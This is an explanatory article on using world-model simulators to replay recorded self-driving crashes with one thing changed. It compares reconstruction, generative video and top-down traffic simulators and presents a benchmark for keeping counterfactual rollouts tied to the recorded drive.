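# Diagnosing self-driving failures with counterfactuals simulated in world models

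## What a simulated counterfactual is asked to show about a driving failure

When a self-driving car crashes, its developers can rerun the recorded drive in a simulator with one thing changed to see whether the crash still happens. They might make the car brake earlier, remove a truck from the scene, or correct the car's forecast of where a pedestrian was heading. The result is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in that drive had one thing been different. If the change prevents the crash, the developers have a candidate for its cause. Earlier methods relied on simulators that programmers wrote by hand. Newer ones can use a world model, a neural network that has learned from recordings to simulate driving, to generate the camera images or traffic of a drive that never took place.

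In an invented example, a self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h when a delivery van comes out of a side street 30 metres ahead and stops across the lane. The driving policy is the program that turns the car's sensor input into steering, acceleration and braking, and the ego vehicle is the car it controls. On a dry road, where the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the ego vehicle needs about 14 metres to stop. To avoid a collision, the policy has to start braking within roughly 1.2 seconds of the van's appearance. It starts after 1.5 seconds, and the car hits the van at just under 30 km/h.

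### Why the recording does not contain the cause

The factual log, which records what happened in the drive, shows that the braking began 0.3 seconds too late but not why. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical driving policy as a chain. Sensing gathers raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, and perception turns the data into objects on a road. Prediction then forecasts where those objects will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes. Faults at several of these stages could have caused the same delay and the same damage. Perhaps perception reported the van only when half of it was in the lane. Perhaps perception reported it at once, but prediction forecast that it would wait at the junction. Or perhaps both were right, but the planner wrongly calculated that the van would clear the lane in time.

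Reading the messages that passed between these components helps an inspector, but less than one might hope. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses the US National Transportation Safety Board's report to examine the first fatal collision between a self-driving vehicle and a pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact and classed her as a stationary vehicle. At 1.5 seconds, when she had entered its lane, it classed her as an unknown static obstacle and planned a path around her, not expecting her to move. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. According to the Board, the changing classifications kept clearing the record of her movement, so the vehicle could not forecast her path correctly.

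The internal messages show that the vehicle detected her and followed its own plan, so the controls were sound. But Wan and colleagues argue that the messages alone cannot settle whether the wrong forecast was a fault of the prediction component or resulted from an error in perception. The messages also cannot rule out that the planner was unprepared for someone crossing there and would have failed even with a correct forecast. Separating these possibilities requires asking what would have happened if perception had classified her correctly, or if the forecast had been right. The messages are also hard to read by eye, since such a system can produce more than 100 of them a second, and a single planning message can hold over a thousand numbers.

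### Running the drive again

The least demanding way to try to answer such a question is to feed the recorded images to an altered policy and note when it commands braking. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the policy's actions do not affect what comes next. If the altered policy commands braking 0.9 seconds after the van appears, the next recorded images still come from a car doing 50 km/h. The test can show that the command came earlier, but not whether the car would have stopped. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests take few resources and are repeatable, but miss errors that build up over time, interactions with other road users, and the policy's ability to recover from a mistake. They can also mislead about which policy is better. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), reports that some policies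 change places in the ranking when testing moves from open loop to closed loop.

In a closed loop, the policy's actions change what it sees next. If the policy brakes, for example, the simulator moves the ego vehicle a shorter distance and produces the view from there, and the policy then acts on that view. A simulated run built step by step in this way is called a rollout.

A world model can play the simulator's part in this loop. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term to an early proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a control system with an added module that learns to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They write the modern version as a probability distribution:

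p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the scene at time t, a_t is the action, o_{t+1} is the next observation (in driving, typically the next camera frame), r_t is a reward that scores the step, and θ is the network's learned parameters. Given the scene and a press of the brake, the model predicts the next scene and the next image. In traffic the true state is never fully in view, so the model has to infer s_t from the history of observations and actions. In the example, the history contains no sign that a van is coming until its bonnet shows at the corner.

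Developers already use world models to ask "what if" questions. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in US cities, describes a world model that its engineers can use to replay a recorded drive along the original route or a new one, and to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. Waymo's own account gives demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the simulated events match what would have happened.

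### Three kinds of causal question

The question "Did late braking cause the crash?" can mean several things, and evidence that answers one version may be useless for another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives each level its own notation, where x is an action or condition and y is an outcome.

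Questions about seeing concern how likely an outcome y is when we observe x, written P(y | x). For example, how often did a collision follow when a car in the fleet braked more than 1.2 seconds after another vehicle emerged? We can answer this with a large enough collection of driving logs, but the answer may be weak evidence about causes, because cars may brake late mostly on dark, wet streets, where collisions are more common anyway.

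Questions about doing concern the effect of an action in general, written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets x rather than observing it. For example, how many collisions will remain if engineers make the policy brake within one second whenever a vehicle emerges? They could find out on a test track by randomly choosing which runs get the early braking.

Questions about imagining concern one past case. Their notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. In the example, the van came out, the car braked after 1.5 seconds, and they collided. If the car had braked after 1.0 second on the same dry road, they would not have collided, because the car would have stopped about two metres short of the van.

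The last two kinds of question are easy to confuse, but a small change to the example shows the difference. Suppose the log shows the car hitting the van at 39 km/h instead of 29, after the same 1.5 seconds. That would mean the brakes were slowing it by only about 4 metres per second every second, perhaps because of diesel on the road. With so little grip, braking after 1.0 second would still have ended in a collision, at about 29 km/h. Track tests on dry asphalt might correctly show that braking within a second prevents nearly every collision of this type, but that answer about doing would be wrong for this drive. The evidence for the low grip is the speed at impact, which was logged after the moment at which the counterfactual changes the braking. Working back from such evidence to the hidden facts of a drive is called abduction.

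A model that can be used to answer questions at Pearl's highest level, imagining, can also be used for questions at the two lower levels, but the reverse does not hold. Even a perfect experiment cannot answer questions about imagining, according to Pearl, because nobody can observe how patients who have already taken a drug would have fared without it. Courts still need such answers to apply the "but for" test in civil law, under which a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would probably not have happened without the defendant's action.

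We can never observe what would have happened on a road if a vehicle had acted differently. As Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, each stretch of driving happens under exactly one action, and no camera records what would have followed from another. Staging the scene again with a second van produces a new drive, with its own driver, tyres and timing, so it only adds evidence about what happens when a vehicle takes that action. Zhang and colleagues also observe that people who examine logs for incident analysis, safety audits or questions of liability want to know about the drive that took place. They can get that answer only from a model of how the drive works, so its accuracy depends on the model's.

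### Diagnosing the driver and diagnosing the simulator

Because the simulator can also make errors, "diagnosis" can refer to two different tasks. Diagnosing the driver means finding what made the driving policy fail, while diagnosing the simulator means finding which of its errors made the policy look better or worse than it is.

To diagnose the driver, an investigator reproduces the failure and then changes the policy, its inputs or its surroundings until the failure goes away. Wan and colleagues replace one component's output with the correct output, which a simulator can supply, and run the scene again. *ACAV* (2024) works from the recording of an accident and checks the forecast, then the choice of manoeuvre, then the planned motion. Feng and colleagues first look for the object that triggered the accident and then for the faulty setting inside the policy. In one of their cases, a car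 stopped in a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked a little like a red light to the part of the policy that determines when to brake. All three methods look for a fault in the car.

To diagnose the simulator, the investigator keeps the policy fixed and compares two worlds. Suppose the policy in the example had passed thousands of side-street scenes in a world model before it met the van. The world model will have made many errors in those scenes, most of them harmless. Showing a van in the wrong shade of white doesn't affect the result, but showing it halting at the corner when a real one would have pulled out turns a crash into a pass. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee et al., 2026) looks for the errors responsible for the transfer gap, which is the difference between a policy's result in the real environment and its result in the world model.

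A case study by Li and colleagues shows how easily the two diagnoses can be confused. They tested a driving policy, Alpamayo 1.5, in a scene where the car waits at a red light at night, using images from two sources. NuRec renders views from a neural reconstruction, a 3D model fitted to one recorded drive, and OmniDreams is a world model that generates each frame afresh. Only the images differed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) also uses this design to isolate the effect of the image source on the policy. With NuRec's images, the car barely moved, averaging 0.09 metres over ten runs. With OmniDreams's images, the red light faded within a second and was green by two seconds, and the car drove off, covering 3.28 metres on average.

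In the OmniDreams rollouts, the policy responded sensibly to a green light that the simulator had made up. Anyone who took those rollouts as evidence about the policy would report that it runs red lights, and might retrain it. NuRec is also a model, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison is between two renderings of one drive, not between a rendering and the road.

Errors of this kind can also send an investigator to the wrong part of the policy. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics in which a robot that is supposed to collect a cloth grasps it and drops it. In the world model's version, the same policy reaches for the basket instead. Both attempts fail, so counting successes and failures would show no difference between them. But dropping the cloth suggests poor execution, while reaching for the basket suggests poor planning, so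 engineers who trusted the rollout would work on the planner.

Methods for diagnosing the driver came before methods for diagnosing the world model. In January 2024, Wan and colleagues presented their method as the first to find the causes of driving violations automatically. In November 2026, Li and colleagues knew of no earlier work that traces a learned world model's transfer gap to particular steps of a failed run. Researchers had long measured how inaccurate world models are, on average or step by step, but those measurements don't show which inaccuracies mattered to a failure.

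The two diagnoses overlap when developers train a policy in simulation or approve it based on simulated tests. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes steering policies that were trained in a simulator and then deployed in driver-assistance products. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses a single world model both to reproduce a policy's failures for diagnosis and to train the policy. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a policy can learn to exploit its simulator's inaccuracies, so that the actions that look best in the rollouts fail in real traffic.

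On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Its approval process provides for testing in validated virtual environments (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

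Suppose the policy in the example learned to drive in a world model where vans always stop at the corner. Developers who diagnosed only the policy would correctly find that it had wrongly predicted this van would wait, but they would not learn where that prediction came from. If they retrained the policy in the same world model, it would learn to make the same prediction again.

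## How world models replay and alter a drive

To test whether the car in the example would have missed the van by braking half a second earlier, a simulator has to produce the positions every road user would have had from that moment on and the images the car's cameras would have recorded. The log contains neither, because it records only what actually happened. Some simulators produce only the positions, some produce only the images, and a few of the newest produce both.

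### Three kinds of simulator

NVIDIA's neural reconstruction system, NuRec, fits its 3D model to synchronised footage from several of the recorded car's cameras before any simulation begins. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. NuRec then produces the image a camera would take from a requested position.

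That image is good as long as the requested position is close to the recorded path. Farther away, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the image shows blur and ghosting, parts of the scene are missing and stray geometry floats in the air, because the cameras never captured what the new view should show. How much this matters depends on the change. If the car brakes earlier but stays in its lane, its cameras only pass through places the recorded cameras also passed through, at slightly different times. If it swerves around the van, or turns right where the recorded car went straight, the simulator needs views that nobody filmed. Moving people are hard to reproduce even on the recorded path, because reconstruction works poorly on bending limbs.

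A generative video model, the second kind, creates each frame from what it has learned about how driving footage looks. OmniDreams and the Waymo World Model are both of this kind. OmniDreams generates the next few frames from one real camera image that sets the starting scene, a schematic of the road and its users, a text description of the conditions, and the frames it has already generated. It does not need footage of a place, so it can continue the drive down a street the recorded car never entered.

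NVIDIA tested how realistic video from the two kinds of simulator, represented by NuRec and OmniDreams, stays away from the recorded path. It ran driving policies in both simulators, replayed each resulting trajectory through both, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the recorded drive. It scored the groups by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated videos with those of real ones. A lower score means a closer resemblance. Near the recorded path, the two simulators scored about the same. As the distance grew, NuRec's score worsened quickly, while OmniDreams' score stayed much steadier.

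FVD measures whether footage resembles real driving in general. It cannot show whether a parked car that appears in a side street was really there, and off the recorded path there is no footage to check against. An investigator can at least tell from a reconstruction's smeared picture that the data have run out, but a generated street can look flawless and still be wrong. NVIDIA has also combined reconstruction and generation by training a version of OmniDreams to clean up damaged NuRec images while keeping the layout of the scene, but the model still fills in the missing parts from what it learned about streets in general.

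The third kind does not produce realistic images. Simulators such as Waymax and PufferDrive represent each road user as a shape on a map, seen from above, and calculate where the shapes go next. This takes so little computation that developers can run huge numbers of drives in parallel, mostly to train policies by trial and error. The drawback for diagnosis is that the policy is given the positions of road users and doesn't have to perceive them. In the van example, such a simulator could help test whether the planner misjudged the gap, but it could not reveal that perception had reported the van late unless the investigator added the delay by hand.

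### One cycle of the loop

A closed-loop system can combine these kinds, so that one component computes where everything is and another renders it. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, works this way. Its runtime tracks the simulated drive and calls separate services for the driving policy, the physics, the other traffic and the camera images. NuRec usually generates the images, but OmniDreams can replace it.

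Suppose the van's bonnet has just come into view. The policy (Alpamayo in NVIDIA's demonstrations) receives the latest camera frames and returns a trajectory for the car. The runtime passes this trajectory through its physics service and gets the paths of the other road users, either from the log or from a traffic model. It then calculates where the car and everything around it will be at each upcoming video frame.

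The OmniDreams server uses these positions to draw a schematic picture for each camera. Lane lines, crossings, signs and traffic lights appear as simple lines and surfaces, and road users as shaded boxes, each placed where the real object would appear in the image. The network then refines random noise in two passes into images that fit the schematic, the text description and its own earlier frames. AlpaSim sends each image to the policy at the moment a real camera would have taken it, and the policy plans again.

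Written as a probability, a video of T steps is a product of predictions, each of which depends on everything generated before it:

p(x¹, …, x^T) = ∏ p(x^i | x^1, …, x^{i−1})

Here x^i is the network's compressed representation of the video at step i. Each factor is also conditioned on the schematic and the text. No factor depends on later steps, so the policy can change course between steps and the subsequent video will reflect the change.

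OmniDreams generates frames in chunks of 8 for one camera and 16 for four. Within a chunk, neither the car nor the traffic can change path, because a change halfway through would invalidate the whole chunk. At 30 frames per second a chunk of 16 lasts 533 milliseconds, and when NVIDIA compared policies in OmniDreams and NuRec, it had them replan at that interval. A car doing 50 km/h covers more than seven metres in that time. The crash with the van depended on a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the simulation loop itself could introduce a delay as long as the one under investigation. NVIDIA aims to shrink the chunk in later models, eventually to a single frame.

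NVIDIA built OmniDreams on Cosmos, its general-purpose video model, and trained it further on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The model learned what driving footage looks like from about 16,600 of those hours, and learned to follow the schematic from the other 4,944, which came with precise labels of roads and road users. On one GB300, a data-centre processor, it produces 68 frames per second for a single camera, more than twice real time. With four cameras, the same processor produces 12 frames per second for each, and NVIDIA needed 16 processors to reach 105. Reconstruction takes far less computing power to run, but each scene first needs its own 3D model.

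### Why small errors grow

OmniDreams learns to predict the next frames from real footage, but in a rollout it predicts them from frames it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The generated frames contain small faults of a kind never found in real footage, and the next frames inherit those faults and add others.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on the share of an error that survives from one step to the next. Let e_n be the error after n steps, a the share that carries over and δ the fresh error that each step adds:

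e_{n+1} = a·e_n + δ

A 20-second rollout takes about 38 chunks of 16 frames. With δ set to 1 and no initial error, a carry-over of 0.9 keeps the total error below 10 however long the rollout lasts. If errors carry over in full, the total after 38 chunks is 38. If the earlier error grows by 5% with each chunk, the total is about 108.

The value of a will differ between parts of the picture. AlpaSim calculates the positions of all road users and sends them again for every chunk, so if OmniDreams draws the van slightly out of place once, the next schematic corrects the position. It can't correct details that it leaves out. In NVIDIA's sample schematic, signs and signals are plain grey, which suggests that the colour of a traffic light has to come from the opening image and the frames since. The red light that turned green in the case study by Li and colleagues is the kind of error one would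 expect from this setup.

OmniDreams also has a short memory. When it generates a new frame for one camera, it can directly use only the opening image and the last 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. With four cameras, the window is 32 frames, or just over a second. Older details affect the new frame only to the extent that the schematic or later frames preserve them.

To reduce drift, NVIDIA added a training stage in which the model continues its own generated video instead of real footage. A second network compares the result with real driving, and NVIDIA uses the comparison to correct the model. NVIDIA first used a second network trained only on short clips, then got better results by repeating the stage with one trained on longer clips. In 20-second rollouts, FVD over the last five seconds fell from 409.2 to 268.4.

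The improved model still drifted. Its score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 151.0 in the next five and 202.5 in the five after that, and by the end of the 20 seconds it was nearly three times as bad as at the start. On its project page, NVIDIA claims "stable multi-minute rollouts without obvious visual collapse". That claim is based on watching the videos, since the scores cover only 20 seconds. Diagnosis also requires more than visual stability, because a video can look coherent for minutes while one detail that the policy depends on goes wrong.

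### What an investigator can change

All three kinds of world model let an investigator give the ego vehicle a different path, within the limits already described. They differ more in what else an investigator can alter. In a reconstruction, developers can change how the recorded road users move, but they struggle to add new objects or convincing new conditions, because the model holds only what the cameras captured. In a model of positions, developers can easily add a car or make one faster, but they can't add fog or glare, because the model doesn't represent either.

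Generative models are the most flexible. With OmniDreams, a developer can change the weather or the time of day through the text description, and the layout of the road and its users through the schematic. The developer can also edit the opening image, but these inputs have to agree. When NVIDIA's researchers pasted an unusual object into the opening image alone, the schematic showed nothing in its place, and the video often had visual faults and inconsistent motion. They addressed this by training another version with some of the moving boxes randomly removed, so that the model learned to keep generating an object without a box. The inputs must also agree when an object is removed. An investigator who wants to know what the car would have done without the van must remove it from both the schematic and the image if it is already in view at the start.

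An edit should also not alter parts of the scene it was not meant to change. NVIDIA shows several versions of a single scene in which the road and distant background look stable. This illustration is encouraging, but it does not establish whether a policy would respond as if only the intended changes had been made.

Waymo's model, which builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3, has similar controls. Engineers can steer the car, rearrange the road layout, set the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a change in words. The model generates both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements of a laser scanner. In one of Waymo's demonstrations, the simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle travelling the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar data as the car evades it. When a drive is replayed along a new route,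 a reconstruction breaks down visually once the car leaves the original route. Waymo judges that the generated version stays realistic and consistent, but does not support this with measurements.

### Whether the other traffic reacts

When an investigator changes what the ego vehicle does, replaying the other vehicles from the log can give misleading results, however realistic the images are. Suppose a taxi was following ten metres behind the car when the van came out. In the log, the car began braking after 1.5 seconds, and the taxi's driver slowed down in response. If the investigator makes the car brake half a second earlier but replays everyone else from the log, the taxi slows no earlier than before and may run into the back of the car. The simulator would then report a new collision that an attentive driver would have avoided.

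Wang Liang, Baidu's chief architect of driving technology, makes the same complaint about replay in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026). If a new version of the policy changes lanes a second earlier than the old one, the recorded vehicles still move as they did before, and the scene stops making sense. Such scripted traffic may also distort published results. When NVIDIA ran Alpamayo 1.5 through 574 reconstructed scenes, the car had a collision in 6.9% of them, with rear collisions in 5.3% of all scenes. Vehicles behind the car that cannot respond to it would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that brakes too sharply.

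OmniDreams does not solve the problem by itself. NVIDIA calls it a reactive environment, and its images respond to the ego vehicle's movements, but the boxes in the schematic determine where the other vehicles go. Those vehicles react only if whatever moves the boxes does. A traffic model can move the boxes in response to the ego vehicle, but the simulation then relies on a second model, which may also be wrong about how drivers behave.

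Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, presented its Apollo World simulator on 3 November 2026. According to *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026), AI-driven cars and pedestrians in the simulator respond to the vehicle under test, and simulated camera and lidar data feed back into its driving policy. *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (机器之心, 2026) explains the mechanism in more detail. The model takes the car's steering, throttle and brake signals together with the current scene, predicts the car and the traffic jointly, and starts the next step from the result. Engineers can make the traffic denser or the other drivers more aggressive. In one demonstration, a neighbouring vehicle merges if the car takes an elevated road, but may stop and wait if the car stays on the street below.

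The figures Baidu released are about scale. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Baidu trained the model on more than a billion frames and that the system can generate up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day. Baidu's road tests average more than 700,000 km for each new version of its policy, a distance Apollo World could cover in about a week. These distances don't show that the simulation is accurate, because a simulator that wrongly made every van stop at the corner could generate just as much driving.

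### Predicting the traffic together with the picture

Instead of relying on a separate traffic model, the video model can learn how other vehicles react. This is hard to learn from ordinary footage, because vehicles hide one another and a movement of ten pixels covers much more ground for a distant car than for a near one. When NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams without boxes for the other vehicles, cars vanished or made implausible manoeuvres at complex junctions.

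In *BirdDreams*, Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST respond by generating two videos at once. One shows the view through the windscreen. The other is a schematic from above that shows vehicles as plain blocks, red at the front and blue at the back, on a square of road about 69 metres across. The two parts of the network share information as they generate the videos, so the top view contributes clear information about motion and the camera view contributes details such as the state of a traffic light. The basic model needs only one camera image to start, without a map or a list of vehicles.

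The top view also gives the researchers a way to steer. Each metre of road always takes up the same number of pixels, about seven, so if the car moves forward by ten metres, everything that stands still slides down the picture by about 69 pixels. BirdDreams applies this shift to the last schematic it generated:

B̃_t(u) = B_r( Π[ R(θ_r)ᵀ ( R(θ_t) Π⁻¹(u) + p_t − p_r ) ] )

B_r is that last schematic, from moment r, when the car was at position p_r with heading θ_r. B̃_t is the shifted version for a later moment t, when the chosen path puts the car at p_t with heading θ_t. R rotates a point by an angle, and Π converts metres into pixels. For each pixel u of the new picture, the formula computes which piece of road the pixel represents and copies what B_r shows there. The result shows how the scene would look if only the ego vehicle had moved. The network uses it as a guide and predicts what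 the other vehicles do.

Seo and colleagues first measured how closely the generated video follows a prescribed path. They gave the model the car's trajectory from each real drive, recovered the car's path from both the generated and the real footage, and averaged the distance between the two paths. Across 200 clips from a public NVIDIA dataset, the average was 3.83 metres, compared with 5.88 for a version of OmniDreams that also generates video without a schematic. On the public nuScenes dataset, it was 3.42 metres, compared with 5.38. These are clear improvements, but an error of nearly four metres is still about twice the margin by which the car in the example would have stopped short of the van. Some of that error may come from the difficulty of recovering a path from video.

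Altered drives have no real footage to compare with, so the researchers asked people to judge them. They gave BirdDreams and a version of OmniDreams the same opening images, road layouts and changed ego paths, and both models had to predict the other vehicles. Twenty-five people each compared 15 pairs of videos and said in which one the surrounding vehicles behaved more realistically. They chose BirdDreams in 57% of the 375 comparisons and OmniDreams in 24%, and saw no difference in the rest.

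The judges also marked what was wrong with the videos they rejected. They flagged impossible motion, such as cars that slid or vanished, in OmniDreams's video in 27% of all comparisons and in BirdDreams's in 9%. The gap was much smaller for a missing reaction to another vehicle, at 19% and 11%. As a share of each model's losses, missing reactions were more common for BirdDreams (almost half) than for OmniDreams (a third). Most of BirdDreams's gain therefore seems to come from more realistic vehicle motion, and less of it from better responses to the ego vehicle. Even a realistic response may differ from the one that the actual driver would have made.

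In one example of that last difficulty, Seo and colleagues kept the opening image, the road layout and the changed ego path the same and varied only the random noise from which the video starts. The ego vehicle collided with another car in one rollout but not in the next. Both outcomes are plausible, but in a recorded crash the other driver had a particular intention and reaction time, which the opening image does not contain.

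## Keeping the counterfactual tied to the recorded drive

The rest of the recording usually shows much of what the opening image leaves out. In the running example, an investigator with the full log knows that a van came out, when it came out and where it stopped. A counterfactual should keep those facts and change only what the new action would have changed. World models do not do this by default, because developers normally give them only the images from before the change and a new path for the car.

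### Why a new action is not enough

Zhang and colleagues, at Purdue University and Bosch, call the output of that procedure direct prediction. The developers of several driving world models, including Vista and Drive-WM, have presented it as counterfactual reasoning. To show what it lacks, Zhang and colleagues write H for the history up to the moment of change, F⁺ for the rest of the recorded video, a′ for the new action and Y for the video that follows:

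direct prediction: p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

counterfactual: p(Y_{a′} | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Here w is a complete state of the world, including things the cameras have not yet captured, such as a van behind the corner or diesel on the road. Both formulas average over possible worlds and use the same rule for what follows from an action in a given world. They differ only in the weights. Direct prediction weights each world by how well it fits the history, while the counterfactual also uses what the cameras recorded afterwards.

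An investigator might want to know whether slowing down just before the junction would have prevented the crash. The history before the slowdown ends with an empty street. If ten equally likely worlds share this history and a van comes out in only one of them, nine out of ten direct predictions will show an empty road on average, and a batch of five will miss the van 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The van appears in the recording, which rules out the nine empty worlds, so every counterfactual rollout should contain it.

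More training would not help, because a perfect model would also show the van in one rollout out of ten. That rate is correct for a developer who wants to know how risky such junctions are in general, but it is misleading for diagnosis, because the crash disappears from at least 90% of rollouts whatever the car does. Slowing down would seem to prevent the crash, but so would an irrelevant change, such as switching the radio station. An investigator can check for this by giving the model the action the car actually took. If the crash usually disappears then too, its disappearance under a new action is not evidence about the cause.

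Direct prediction can also get the general effect of an action wrong. Human drivers often brake because they have noticed a hazard that the camera has not yet captured. A model trained on their logs may learn that braking accompanies hazards, and then generate a hazard whenever someone asks for braking. According to Zhang and colleagues, feeding an action to the model is equivalent to imposing it on the world only if the logged action carried no information about the world beyond what the history contains.

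Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual begins with abduction, which here means inferring w. An action step then replaces what the car did, and a prediction step works out what follows in the inferred world:

w ~ p(w | H, F⁺) → a′ → Y_{a′} = G(w, a′)

G is the mechanism that turns a world and an action into an outcome. Most of the difficulty lies in abduction, which means estimating the hidden factors from the recorded drive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes rollouts that lack a sound estimate of these factors as "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

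### A benchmark where the answer is known

Zhang and colleagues built their test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that can rerun the same world exactly, so that they would have a true counterfactual to compare with. They made 186 cases from 72 starting arrangements of the ego vehicle and one other vehicle. The other vehicle comes out of a side street in 60 cases, cuts in ahead in 45, and brakes in front of the ego vehicle in 81.

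They ran each world three times. The first run is the factual log, in which the event happens. In the second, the true counterfactual P, the same event happens but the ego vehicle moves differently. The third, U, repeats the ego vehicle's new motion without the event, so the vehicle in the side street, for example, stays there. Each run has 25 frames at 10 frames per second. The first 15 frames are shared history, and the last 10 are the one-second window to predict. In P and U, the ego vehicle covers 1.6 times its recorded distance during that second, 0.4 times that distance, or none.

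The main score measures whether a predicted video Ŷ looks more like the world with the event or the one without it:

Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U)

Rec(Ŷ) = [Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)]

Here s is the average similarity of matching frames, as computed by an image-recognition network. A video identical to U scores 0 and one identical to P scores 1. Suppose the similarity between P and U is 0.90, so Δ(P) = 0.10 and Δ(U) = −0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.80 to P and 0.84 to U then scores (−0.04 + 0.10) / 0.20, or 0.3. Zhang and colleagues call this score the recovered fraction, but it is not the fraction of cases in which the event appears. A video equally similar to both references scores 0.5, even if it resembles neither closely.

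They tested Vista, which generates video by removing noise step by step, and DrivingWorld, which predicts images piece by piece, the way a language model predicts words. Each model made direct predictions, then predictions that also used evidence from the rest of the log. The table gives the recovered fractions, averaged over five sets of random draws, with DINOv2 as the image-recognition network.

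| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with later evidence | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle leaves side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle in front brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Direct predictions generally looked more like the world in which nothing happened. The side-street cases are the cleanest test, because the history contains no sign of the event, and they show the largest gain. The braking cases are harder to interpret. If the ego vehicle speeds up, the vehicle in front grows in the image whether or not it brakes, so P and U look alike. A second image-recognition network, CLIP, gave similar overall results, with a rise from 0.33 to 0.65 for Vista and from 0.24 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld.

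### Copying the evidence into the new view

The method behind these gains needs no further training. It treats the later recorded frames as partial evidence about the world and shifts that evidence to the viewpoint the ego vehicle's camera would have had in the counterfactual. For example, if the car had been five metres farther back when the van crossed the lane, the camera would still have seen the van, but smaller and from a slightly different angle.

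A neural network first estimates the depth of each pixel in the frames recorded after the change. The method uses the visible road surface and the camera's known height to convert these estimates into metres, producing a cloud of coloured 3D points. It then projects the points into the view from the ego vehicle's new position at the same instant. It fills some of the gaps with pixels from neighbouring frames if those frames agree with one another.

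Other gaps remain because the new view includes places the recorded camera never saw, such as the road behind a bus. The world model fills these gaps, treating the transported pixels around them as fixed. The model's encoding and decoding can blur the transported pixels, so a last step pastes them back and blends the edges.

Zhang and colleagues ran the method without its last two stages to see where the gain came from. Transport alone, with direct prediction filling the gaps, reached 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, almost the same as the full method. The last two stages mainly improved image quality. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the true counterfactual, Vista's error fell from 0.423 to 0.195 with transport and to 0.169 with the full method. So the van appears in the counterfactual because the method copied it from the log, and the world model adds little more than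 the surrounding scenery.

Another check gave the method the wrong frames as evidence. Frames from half a second earlier produced a recovered fraction of only 0.40 for Vista and 0.41 for DrivingWorld. Frames from a different case with the same type of event produced 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 from the right frames in the same test. Only LPIPS clearly separated these frames from the right ones, with an error of more than 0.55 for both models, at least twice that of the right frames. A high recovered fraction therefore shows that the right type of event is present, but not that it is the event from this drive.

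On one A100 processor, the method takes about 90 seconds per case with Vista and 108 with DrivingWorld, roughly twice as long as direct prediction. The benchmark is easier than one with swerves would be, because the ego vehicle always stays on its recorded path and changes only its timing, so the method rarely has to generate views from entirely new positions. Neither world model had been trained on CARLA's images, which may have made the direct predictions worse than they would be on real footage. But even a model trained on those images could not have inferred from the history that a car was about to emerge.

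### After the first second

Copying pixels from the log, like replaying its traffic, assumes that nobody else reacts to the ego vehicle's new motion. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to about a second after the change, because drivers need roughly that long to notice and respond. In CARLA, they made the assumption true by scripting the other vehicles. In their appendix, they describe a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down. The transported pixels would show that pedestrian still walking.

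One second is too short for the van example. If the car had started braking 1.0 second after the van appeared, it would still have been doing about 25 km/h a second later, with nearly six metres to go. It would have taken another second to stop, and by then the van driver and the driver of the taxi behind the car would both have had time to respond.

The log also becomes weaker evidence as it goes on, because it records responses to what the car actually did. The van's driver may have stopped across the lane because he saw the car coming at him without slowing. If the car had braked at once, he might have driven on. The car hit the van 2.3 seconds after the van appeared, so an investigator can't use the footage after that to determine where an undamaged van would have gone.

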